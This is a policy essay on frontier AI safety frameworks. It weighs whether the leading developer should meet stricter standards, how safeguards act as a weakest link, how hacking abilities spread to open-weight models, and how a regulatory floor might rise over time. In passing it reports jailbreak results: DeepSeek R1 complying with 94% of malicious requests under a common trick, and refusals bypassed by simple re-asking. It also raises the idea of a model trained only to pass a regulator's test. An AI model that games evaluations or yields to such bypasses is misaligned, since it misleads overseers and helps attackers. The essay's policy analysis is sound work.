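In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several of the companies measured risk relative to competitors, and the researchers warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each made this comparison differently in their 2025 frameworks.

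OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm what the rival had done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

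Google DeepMind set no such conditions in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It recommended some measures for the whole industry because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. It also warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

Meta built a comparison with other developers' models into its danger threshold. It promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk enough. If a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable it and so hadn't crossed the threshold.

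These differences affect how far standards could fall. If developers A and B both follow OpenAI's clause, neither can use it to undercut the other, because each must keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But if a rival has no such clause, A could still lower its safeguards to just above that rival's. Under Google DeepMind's wording, A and B could each wait for the other to adopt a safeguard first without breaking their word. Under Meta's test, the first company to release a dangerous system could weaken the duty of every company after it.

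None of these three frameworks promised stricter safeguards when the company was ahead, so Anthropic's first commitment is unusual. But companies often revise these documents, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, 34%, for a version of its policy that it has since rewritten.

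### Who decides that a company is ahead?

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a lead, and its responsible scaling officer makes the judgement calls about what the policy means. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework" across the whole policy, because it sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He replies that outsiders can compare the reports companies actually publish, and that rigid promises can make a company's judgement worse. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop work if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them. He doesn't think the company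 made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

This is a good argument against the old policy, but it also applies to the new commitment about leads. Anthropic now has to delay if it finds that a model is highly capable and that no rival is close, so it has a reason to avoid both findings. The second finding is easier to avoid because outsiders can't inspect every rival's unreleased models. A company could advertise its model as the best in the world while privately concluding that it has no clear evidence of a lead.

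"Clear evidence" is also a high bar. Developers keep their best systems secret for months, so a leader could be far ahead without being able to prove it. Karnofsky's reasons for opposing unilateral pauses may explain why Anthropic set the bar so high. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning", and he doesn't expect a policy like this to make any frontier company slow down much unilaterally.

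Karnofsky also worries about cases where a company can't show that the risk is low but can't convince anyone that it is high. Anthropic turned on its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that other people would mostly see a pause in such a case as a false alarm.

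These are strong reasons not to promise a long pause when rivals are close, but they are weaker when a developer has a real lead. Karnofsky grants that a few companies far ahead of all the others could conceivably slow down somewhat. A company could match its promise to the strength of the evidence that it is ahead, with a short delay when it is probably ahead and a longer one when it is clearly ahead.

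The commitments also allow every company to call itself a follower. Suppose developers A and B adopt Anthropic's policy and reach the research threshold at about the same time, both with weak safeguards. Neither has a clear lead or a careful rival to match, so both can comply with the policy without improving, except by copying any easy measures the other adopts. If both started with strong safeguards, each would have to keep up with the other, so the policy is better at preserving a high standard than at creating one.

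This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint but each is tempted to cheat. Karnofsky rejects that model for today's industry because he thinks some companies would take advantage of any pause. He agrees that society can't leave the problem to the companies. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, and conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In early 2026 they thought it was doing less than its own reasoning implied it should.

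In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Amodei (2026) has since proposed a federal law that would include risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. In its October roadmap, Anthropic also planned a policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

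Some critics object mainly to the broken promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, partly because a real pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to think it was better to drop the promise openly than to retain one the company wouldn't follow.

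Williams and Freund welcomed the promise to match competitors' better safeguards and hoped that other companies would copy it. They also suggested inexpensive promises that wouldn't depend on rivals, so Anthropic could make them whether it was ahead or behind. Examples included a minimum budget or staff for safety goals, and board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability level.

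The remaining disagreement is about whether a careful company needs to lead. Amodei argues that the leading company has more influence over others' safety practices, although he notes in a footnote that a company that is behind still has some. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that if Anthropic can raise standards from second place, it has less reason to race for first. In that case, Anthropic could give up more of a lead to take precautions, and lose less influence by doing so, than the collective action argument suggests.

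## Why should whoever is ahead meet a higher standard?

Anthropic's promise to hold back while it has a clear lead is based on the assumption that being ahead gives a developer duties its rivals don't have. Some of the arguments for this assumption are really arguments for strict rules on any dangerous system, whoever built it. An argument supports a stricter standard for the leader only if it gives a reason to treat the leader more strictly than a rival whose system can do the same things.

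### The leader meets new dangers first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why the developers that spend most on computing usually reach new abilities first. Training gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard image test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Small developers can then build what only large ones could afford before, but the large ones use the same savings to build something better. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear at the largest developers first and spread to the others later.

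The second premise is that when a dangerous ability first appears, nobody has experience with it or defences against it. If both premises are true, the leader should test its systems more thoroughly and release them more slowly than a developer repeating what others have done. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the decisions of the largest developers deserve particular scrutiny, and that governments should use the time before an ability spreads to prepare for it.

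Anderljung and colleagues give evidence for the second premise. Some skills appear suddenly as models grow, and nobody can test a general model on every task. Users found that models solved problems much better when told to reason step by step. Years after GPT-3's release, a user found a string of text that made it malfunction. If B releases a system like A's six months later, B can learn from what A's users have found by then, but A had no earlier release to learn from.

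Anderljung and colleagues also suggest that standards could forbid large jumps in capability. A regulator could define a large jump as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms. That limit would mostly affect the leader, because a follower's next model is less likely to go far beyond what others have already tested.

The objection is that danger comes from what a system can do, and A's system doesn't become safer when B builds one like it. B may also have trained its system differently, so its safeguards could fail in ways A's never did. Experience with A's system may justify shortening B's tests, but B still needs filters and security.

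Anderljung and his co-authors disagreed about how to define frontier development. Some preferred to define it as work that aims at new and broad abilities, because a regulator could then apply the rules without first judging whether a model was dangerous. That is a practical reason for basing stricter standards on whether a developer is ahead while tests for danger are poor, but it gets weaker as the tests improve.

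### The lead can itself be dangerous

Some dangers depend on whether a company is ahead of others. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) worry in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that if a leading company automates its research, its internal systems could become far more capable than anything the public can use. The company might then gain great economic power, or an advantage in hacking or persuasion that nobody else could match.

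Suppose developer A's system can find flaws in banking software that no other system can. A could break into banks that can't defend themselves. Once developer B sells a system with the same ability, the banks can buy it and find the flaws first. A's system is as capable as before, but A has less power over everyone else.

The same reasoning applies to countries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing a Second World War army. He also thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. If a longer lead gives its holder more power over others, and unchecked power is dangerous, then outside oversight should increase with the lead.

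Fist and colleagues admit that this risk is speculative. A developer could also have a long lead and never abuse it, though the same is true of most people whose power the law limits. A bigger problem is that the wrong standard for the leading developer would increase the risk. If the government stops that developer from releasing its best system but lets it keep using the system internally, the gap between what the developer can use and what the public can use will grow.

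Leading developers should therefore meet this danger with openness and controlled access. Fist and colleagues want companies to disclose how much more capable their internal models are than their public ones. A leader can also give defenders early access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China.

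### The leader has time to spend

Safety work takes time, and a developer with a rival close behind may lose its position if it stops to do that work. If developer A leads developer B by six months, A can spend some of that time on safety without B overtaking it. Competition is therefore a weaker excuse for A than for a developer in a tie, so A should do more. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is based on this argument.

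A pause is also easier to arrange early. Pilz and colleagues note that a joint pause is likely to work only while few developers can build the dangerous system, and that falling costs keep increasing the number who can. If only A can build it, A's management can decide to stop. Six months later, B would also have to agree, and after two years, C would too.

But a lead can also protect people from careless rivals. Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to use their better systems for defence, for example to find software flaws before criminals with weaker systems can exploit them. How well this works depends partly on how much better the leaders' systems are. Pilz and colleagues warn that this advantage could shrink if leading developers put safety ahead of capability, so each month a leading developer delays may reduce the protection it can provide.

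This is a good reason for A to keep part of its lead, but not all of it. Being further ahead may offer little protection in biology, for instance, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. A can also continue its defensive work during a delay. Fist and colleagues suggest that when automated research becomes too risky, companies should move staff and computing power into safety research, defences and useful products. A developer that did this would slow its most dangerous work and could still help defenders.

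### The leader's risk is all added risk

Anderljung and colleagues would call an ability dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. They don't use this definition to argue for a stricter standard for the leading developer, but such a standard follows if developers are responsible for the harm they add. When no rival has a comparable model, all of the risk from the leader's model is added risk, so the leader can't claim that the harm would have happened anyway.

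This argument gets stronger as the lead grows. Suppose a weakly protected system creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, and a second such system adds no further risk. If developer A releases one today, the chance of a catastrophe within two years is 21.4%. If developer B would have released a similar system six months later anyway, the chance would have been 16.5% without A's release, so A's release adds only 4.9 percentage points. If B were two years behind, A's release would add all 21.4 points.

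The same numbers show the problem with letting followers use this reasoning too. With a six-month lead, A takes responsibility for 4.9 points. B finds A's system already on the market and truthfully reports that its own adds nothing. Neither company accounts for the other 16.5 points, although either could have made the world safer if the other had also acted.

Companies also have a reason to understate their own share of the risk. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used its old escape clause to carry on, it would have had an incentive to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

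A government can accept this argument for being strict with A without lowering the standard for B. The argument shows that A can't use its rivals as an excuse, but it doesn't follow that B can, and the missing 16.5 points are a strong reason to reject that excuse from B.

### The leader's model is the most valuable one to steal

Anyone who steals the leading model gets the most advanced abilities available, so the leader's security affects how fast every rival advances and how soon criminals get those abilities. A rival can also train its own model on the leader's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic argues in its paper on China that Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones partly by doing this on a large scale, and it wants the government to stop the practice.

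Copying a leading developer's work can be quick and cheap. Anderljung and colleagues describe how Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, and users posted them on several websites within a week. The next month, Stanford researchers used answers from an OpenAI model to train a version of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, for less than $600. The imitation was much less capable than today's leading models, but it shows that a follower might copy some of the leader's work for little money. Thieves can also take a model before its release, when the developer may not have finished testing it.

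The leading company may need a security requirement even though it already wants to protect its most valuable product. In a theft, it would lose only its commercial advantage, while other people would suffer from any attack the thief carried out. It will probably spend too little on security if it considers only its own losses.

The more serious objection is that B's model is worth stealing too. Stealing A's model would advance C by two years, while stealing B's would advance it by 18 months. Strong security at A does little good if thieves can get most of the same benefit from B. If A led B by only two weeks, C would gain almost as much from stealing either model. A much longer lead would justify better security at A than at B, but A's current six-month lead gives only a modest reason for it.

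Anthropic uses a different test in its recommendations for the industry. It recommends securing the most advanced systems against the strongest likely attackers outside any credible safety regime, so developers covered by the same regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats. The level of security depends on how dangerous the model is and who might steal it, so the test is closer to a capability trigger.

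Unlike most other demands on the leader, security helps it keep its lead. Fist and colleagues include protection against theft and distillation among their proposals for extending America's lead over China. People who disagree about whether A should slow down can still agree that it should protect its weights from theft.

### The leader can afford it, and others will copy

Leading developers usually have more money and more safety researchers than the developers behind them. If safety rules are expensive, and those who can most easily pay should bear the greatest cost, the leader should do more. One advantage of compute thresholds, according to Anderljung and colleagues, is that developers who can afford that much computation can probably also afford to comply with the rules. Anthropic also recommends trying to spare smaller developers when deciding who must provide safety arguments.

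Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, add that frontier developers are best placed to invent better safety practices and can cope with uncertain regulation. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, while regulators watch closely how developers comply, then making the rules more specific as everyone learns what works. They would apply this approach to every developer at the frontier, not only the leader.

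Some evidence suggests that other companies copy good practice. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and that these policies helped shape the laws in California, New York and the EU. They also fear that companies will copy Anthropic's decision to weaken its promises.

But a company doesn't have to be ahead to set an example. When Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the model everyone else was trying to match. The revenue thresholds in the state laws also show that money is a poor guide to which company is ahead. The ability to pay is a reason for stricter duties on large companies, whether or not they are ahead.

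Costly rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anderljung and colleagues warn that licensing could concentrate power in the few companies with licences, and that regulators depend on those companies for expertise and may come to favour them. If the government writes the leading company's definition of "safe" into law, that company has helped decide how much its competitors must spend to comply.

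A stricter standard for the leader avoids part of this problem if new companies don't have to pay to meet it. But they would have to pay once they caught up, and the old leader would already have the staff and equipment to comply. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments keep the power to act against abuses of market dominance and consult academics and civil society before writing the rules.

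The last worry is that developers will move to countries with weaker rules. Anderljung and colleagues propose that rules apply to any model that people in a country can use, wherever its developer is based. Most companies would rather comply than lose a large market. The proposal works for products but doesn't cover a developer that moves its research abroad and uses the resulting system only internally. Anthropic proposes that countries harmonise their rules, including the evidence they require.

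### The case for one standard

The main alternative is a single set of rules based on what systems can do. Amodei's essay proposes something close to this. An independent evaluator would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block any model with unacceptable risks. Amodei compares this to aviation, where a new aircraft has to pass safety tests before carrying passengers. Passengers need the same protection whether or not the manufacturer is the market leader.

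The simplest argument for tying safety standards to capability is equal treatment. If two developers' systems can help the same people build the same weapon, the possible victims have the same claim to protection from both. Requiring safeguards from only one developer would treat the other's victims as if they mattered less. In a survey of 51 experts cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 94% thought that AI labs should increase outside scrutiny in proportion to their models' capabilities.

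A single standard also doesn't penalize a company for being ahead. Suppose companies A and B are a week apart, and only the leader must wait three months before a release. Both would then prefer to be second. Each might hide its best results or hold back a finished model until the other had gone first. Some of this delay could improve safety, but the secrecy would not, because regulators and rivals would know less about what was coming.

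A standard triggered by a model's capabilities is also easier to plan for and harder to abuse than one for whoever is ahead. A standard for the leader usually applies to one well-known company, so a government could tighten it to hurt a company it disliked or relax it to help one it favoured. Amodei wants any power to block models to come with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a standard for the leader would need that protection even more.

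These objections are decisive against a rule based on rank alone, but weaker against one that sets everyone's safeguards by capability and then adds a few duties for the leader. Under that rule, equally capable systems would have the same safeguards. A would owe more than B because A has time before a rival catches up and B doesn't.

The complaint about punishing success is also weaker if the leader earns more from being ahead. Pilz and colleagues expect the first developer with a new ability to face little or no competition until others catch up. A could use part of that profit to pay for the extra precautions. This won't help much if A is only a week ahead, which is a reason to require few extra precautions when the lead is short.

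Aviation regulation takes some account of being first. When an aircraft has a new design feature that the existing rules don't cover, American regulators write special conditions for it. These depend on the design, so even the largest manufacturer doesn't face them for an ordinary aircraft. An AI regulator could likewise write special conditions for the first system with a new dangerous ability.

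### Should a careful leader keep its lead?

Some people think a careful leader should protect its lead, and that a stricter standard for the leader could do harm by reducing that lead. Anthropic makes this argument about countries. It believes that whoever builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, and that democracies should set those rules rather than the Chinese Communist Party. It also believes a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It concludes that America should try to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

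Anthropic cites several findings to support its claim that Chinese rivals are less careful. Only three of thirteen top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, which lets users remove the safeguards.

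The same argument applies to companies. A rule that slows only a careful company could put a reckless one ahead. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, warned in an earlier piece that rules which bind only some developers "could end up disadvantaging responsible actors", according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Fist and colleagues likewise say that any policy for pacing AI research should avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies and countries.

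This is the best argument against a strict leader standard, but it depends on facts about the particular leader. Any company can call itself careful, and the companies that make this argument profit from staying ahead. One commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that critics had overlooked the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public. This financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason for someone outside the company to judge whether the leader is more careful than its rivals.

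A country can also keep its lead while its best company slows down. Suppose again that A and B are American and C is the best Chinese developer. If A waits two months, the American lead over China falls from 24 months to 22. Even if A stopped for good, B would still be 18 months ahead of C. Fear of China is therefore a weak reason for A to refuse a short delay, as long as B is reasonably careful. If B isn't, the government should set stricter rules for B.

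Wanting a long lead for the sake of safety also creates a tension. If A always needs its whole lead to stay influential, it can never use any of that lead to make its systems safer. And a very long lead would concentrate the kind of power that worries Fist and colleagues, even if the company holding it started out careful.

### Which arguments support a position trigger?

The arguments support different triggers, and they also call for different duties.

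| Argument | Trigger it supports | Duty it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The leader has time to spend | Position | Delay that depends on the lead |
| The leader's risk is all added risk | Position | A stronger case for safety before release |
| A long lead concentrates power | Position | Outside oversight and early access for defenders |
| The leader meets new dangers first | Position while tests and defences are poor, otherwise only capability | Longer testing and gradual release |
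| The leader's model is the best one to steal | Only capability, unless the lead is long | Security matched to likely attackers |
| The leader can afford it and sets an example | Neither, because it depends on size and conduct | Investment in better safety practices |

The three arguments for a position trigger are weak when the lead is two weeks, because A then has almost no spare time, adds little risk that B wouldn't soon have caused, and has little power that B lacks. All three are strong when the lead is two years. None of them justifies letting B release a dangerous system without safeguards, so a position trigger makes sense only as an addition to a capability trigger.

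## How high should the floor be, and how should it rise?

A stricter standard for developer A doesn't protect people from developer B's system. Once both systems can help someone make a biological weapon, an attacker can use whichever has weaker safeguards. How high the floor should be depends on which dangers work this way and how much time the world has to prepare before other developers catch up with A.

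### Which harms depend on the weakest safeguards?

Suppose 100 people a year try to get help from AI with a biological weapon. Developer A's safeguards stop 99% of them, and developer B's stop 60%. While only A has a capable system, one person gets help. Once B has one too, all 100 can go to B, and 40 get help. The number stays at 40 even if A improves its safeguards until they stop everyone, but it falls to five if B improves its safeguards to 95%.

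Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round island where each landowner builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so nobody gains by building a higher one elsewhere.

The problem is a little less severe with AI, because some attackers won't know whose safeguards are weakest. If half of the 100 people try only A and half try only B, about 20 get help, but nearly all of them still get it from B.

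Safeguards can differ greatly in strength. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's model, with its full production safeguards, refused every request in a test about evading biological screening. Downloadable models are much harder to protect, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and may not even need to. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

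The floor does little about harms that only the best system in the world can cause, such as a leading company's abuse of hacking ability or economic power that no rival can match. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes "frontier targets", where policy needs to track only the most advanced systems, from "fixed-capability targets", where the danger begins at a certain level of ability and remains as that ability gets cheaper. She puts bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the fixed-capability group.

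Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either group. An ability that would let someone break into a bank in April may be useless in October if the bank has fixed its software. The level of ability needed for a dangerous biological attack changes much more slowly, because human bodies can't be updated the way software can.

Loss of control is also a mixed case. The most capable system may be the hardest to control, but a system nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. Pilz and colleagues point out that if a leading developer recognises such a system and refuses to deploy it, falling costs will still let others build one. The floor therefore has to cover this danger, even if the leading developer encounters it first.

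### From the leader to a free download

As training gets cheaper, an ability spreads from the leader to smaller developers, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. By their figures, the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends cut the training cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If the same rates applied to a dangerous ability that Developer A could at first train for $100 million, a medium-sized company could afford to train it after two years, for about $8 million, and a small group of enthusiasts could after four, for about $600,000.

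Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

Publishing a model's weights lets others use it without paying to train their own. If B publishes its weights six months after A's release, C and everyone else can then use a system as good as the one A released. For misuse, the relevant delay is therefore the time until a capable model can first be downloaded, however far behind C's own research is.

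Hacking ability followed this path in 2025 and 2026. AISI compared downloadable models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. One of its tests was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another was a set of 70 separate tasks, and AISI has since added simulated networks with stronger defences.

| Type of test | Closed model | Downloadable model with similar results | Delay |
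|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Networks with stronger defences | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 5 months |

The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest of the new networks. The downloadable models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and $85 with either Claude model.

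The Kimi models show how quickly a follower can catch up. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Three months later, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made it by giving K3 much more of the training that follows the main run, instead of training a new model from scratch. A government that had lowered the floor in July because followers were far behind would have had about three months to raise it again.

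*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data as a precaution, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. But the older K3 had scored only 33%, so the new model was much more dangerous even with the precaution. A floor that only required developers to filter their data would have allowed the release, while a limit on the model's remaining hacking ability might have prevented it.

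New capabilities don't always appear first in the systems trained with the most compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, needed about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. Specialised biology models like it are small and cheap, and developers usually publish the weights. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that removing dangerous data before training could selectively weaken such models, but further training might restore the lost abilities. A floor that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss these models, so a law against biological misuse also needs a threshold based on capability.

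### What can defenders do in the meantime?

Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Bernardi and colleagues divide the preparations by the point at which they interrupt an attack:

- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder to attempt, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.
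- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Software companies can fix flaws, and hospitals can stockpile masks.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards, with backup power or infrastructure for making vaccines quickly.

The leader's own system can help with much of this. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the software companies among them had about seven months to find and fix flaws before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. But somebody still has to install the fixes, and a hospital with old equipment and two technicians can't make as much use of those seven months as a browser company can.

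This preparation is a reason for a lower floor only if it finishes before B catches up, because only then could B do without such expensive safeguards. If banks need four months to fix the flaws A's system can find, they will be ready two months before B's system arrives. But if new treatments for a biological attack take two years, B's system will be available for 18 months before the treatments are. If weak safeguards create a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, as in the earlier example, the chance over those 18 months is 16.5%.

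Defenders also lose time if they learn about the danger late. If A tests its system privately for three months before telling anyone what it can do, the banks have only three months left, and they will be a month late. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers report their plans and test results early and release systems in stages. A staged release gives defenders more time with the system before attackers can use it freely.

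A six-month lead is therefore too short to justify a lower floor against biological weapons, because stockpiles, factories and monitoring networks take longer than that to build. It may be long enough to justify one for a particular set of software flaws, if someone checks that defenders have fixed them. Once the defences are ready, they protect people from A's system as well as B's, so a government that relaxes the standard should relax it for both.

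Keeping the floor high indefinitely would be difficult. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously costly, and somewhat enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. If a dangerous ability eventually costs $600,000 to train, no regulator can inspect everyone who could train it.

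This is a strong argument against relying on the floor forever, but not against having a high one now. The floor has to hold until the defences are ready, and each month it delays the spread of a dangerous ability gives defenders another month to prepare. Toner supports limited efforts of this kind, but warns that if AI progress is very fast, or several new threats arrive at once, defenders may have too little time whatever anyone does.

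Another reason downloadable models need a higher floor at release is that nobody can add a filter to a copy that a stranger has already downloaded. If a regulator raises the standard next year, A and B can add new filters only to the systems they run themselves. A developer that wants to publish weights should have to show that the model will be acceptably safe for as long as people are likely to use it, including after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

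Comparing a new model with those already available is useful for measuring the marginal risk of releasing it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, rates the model's effect on the risk from biological weapons as "Limited" and compares its results on biology tests with those of twelve open models. But if this comparison alone decided which models developers could publish, the most dangerous model already available would become the floor for all the others.

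### Turning the leader's practice into the next floor

The floor has to rise as AI systems improve just to keep people as safe as they were, because a fixed list of safeguards becomes less effective. Suppose a filter lets through one in every 1,000 requests for help with a weapon. If the next model makes each request that gets through five times as likely to lead to a working weapon, the filter can let through only one in 5,000 to keep the risk the same.

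The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, proposed a way to do this in its August 2026 blueprint for federal law. Each covered developer would publish a safety framework for five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- systems that act outside human control

A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and review them periodically. It would look at what developers had promised and published, the government's own technical analysis, independent research, and inspection results. It would then make its own judgement rather than simply average what companies already do. It could add areas of risk to these five but couldn't remove any.

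If A shows that a stronger safeguard works, the regulator can require it from everyone at the next review. But ARI writes that proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it", so the regulator could also demand more than any developer has achieved. The best existing practice may still be inadequate. For example, if nobody can yet protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, requiring everyone to copy the leader would leave that weakness in place. Under ARI's proposal, when people dispute whether a safeguard is good enough, the developer should stop further development or deployment until the dispute is settled.

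The floor could also become simpler without becoming less safe. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if safety research made it unnecessary, but never in a way that reduced the public's safety margin. For example, if one new filter works better than two old ones, developers could drop the old ones, but they couldn't drop a filter merely because a rival did. ARI wants this rule because companies can now revise their promises whenever they like. An earlier statement of the group's conditions, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, says that the top three companies have all weakened or sidestepped their promises within the past two years.

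The regulator would need a good measure of the safety margin for this to work. Counting filters is easy, but it doesn't show how many attackers get through. The regulator would have to repeat its tests on each new model, with testers trying as hard as real attackers to get around the safeguards.

Outside testing is a good candidate for the next floor because developers have already shown it is practical. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. SecureBio found that an early version of the model rarely refused dangerous requests once testers switched off the separate filters around it. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of these requests, and released the model on 17 November. The process took about three weeks, so another developer would find it hard to argue that such testing must delay a release for many months.

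ARI's floor would cover only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company below either threshold could release a dangerous system without meeting the standard. ARI expects the regulator to adjust the compute threshold and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities, but it wants to keep the law focused on the frontier. That focus is wrong for biological weapons. The law should cover any system that can help make one until the world has good defences.

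The reviews would also have to be frequent. In AISI's examples, an ability took between four and seven months to spread from a closed model to one that anyone could download for free, so a regulator that updated its standards every two years could miss the entire spread. ARI would let senior officials halt a dangerous activity between reviews, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Such an order could stop A from running a system but couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

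### Japan's Top Runner programme

Since 1999, Japan has based energy-efficiency standards on the best product on the market. Under its Top Runner programme, officials look for the most efficient product in a category, consider how much further the technology is likely to improve, and set a target for all manufacturers to reach several years later. They can leave out a product that depends on unusual or very expensive technology. A manufacturer that misses the target risks bad publicity and, eventually, a small fine.

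Refrigerators were among the early successes. Officials expected the 2004 target to cut average electricity use by 30.5% from its 1998 level. According to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, average use fell by 55.2%, from about 647 to 290 kilowatt-hours a year. Manufacturers had several years to redesign their products, and they knew the target was achievable because refrigerators that came close to meeting it were already on sale.

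The numbers are less impressive than they look. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the target, since customers like low electricity bills, and officials may have set the target too low, since manufacturers beat it by so much. Japan also had to change its refrigerator test in 2006 because the official figures were far below what refrigerators used in real kitchens. Some of the improvement had been in test results rather than in the products. An AI developer could do the same by training a model to refuse the specific requests in a regulator's test.

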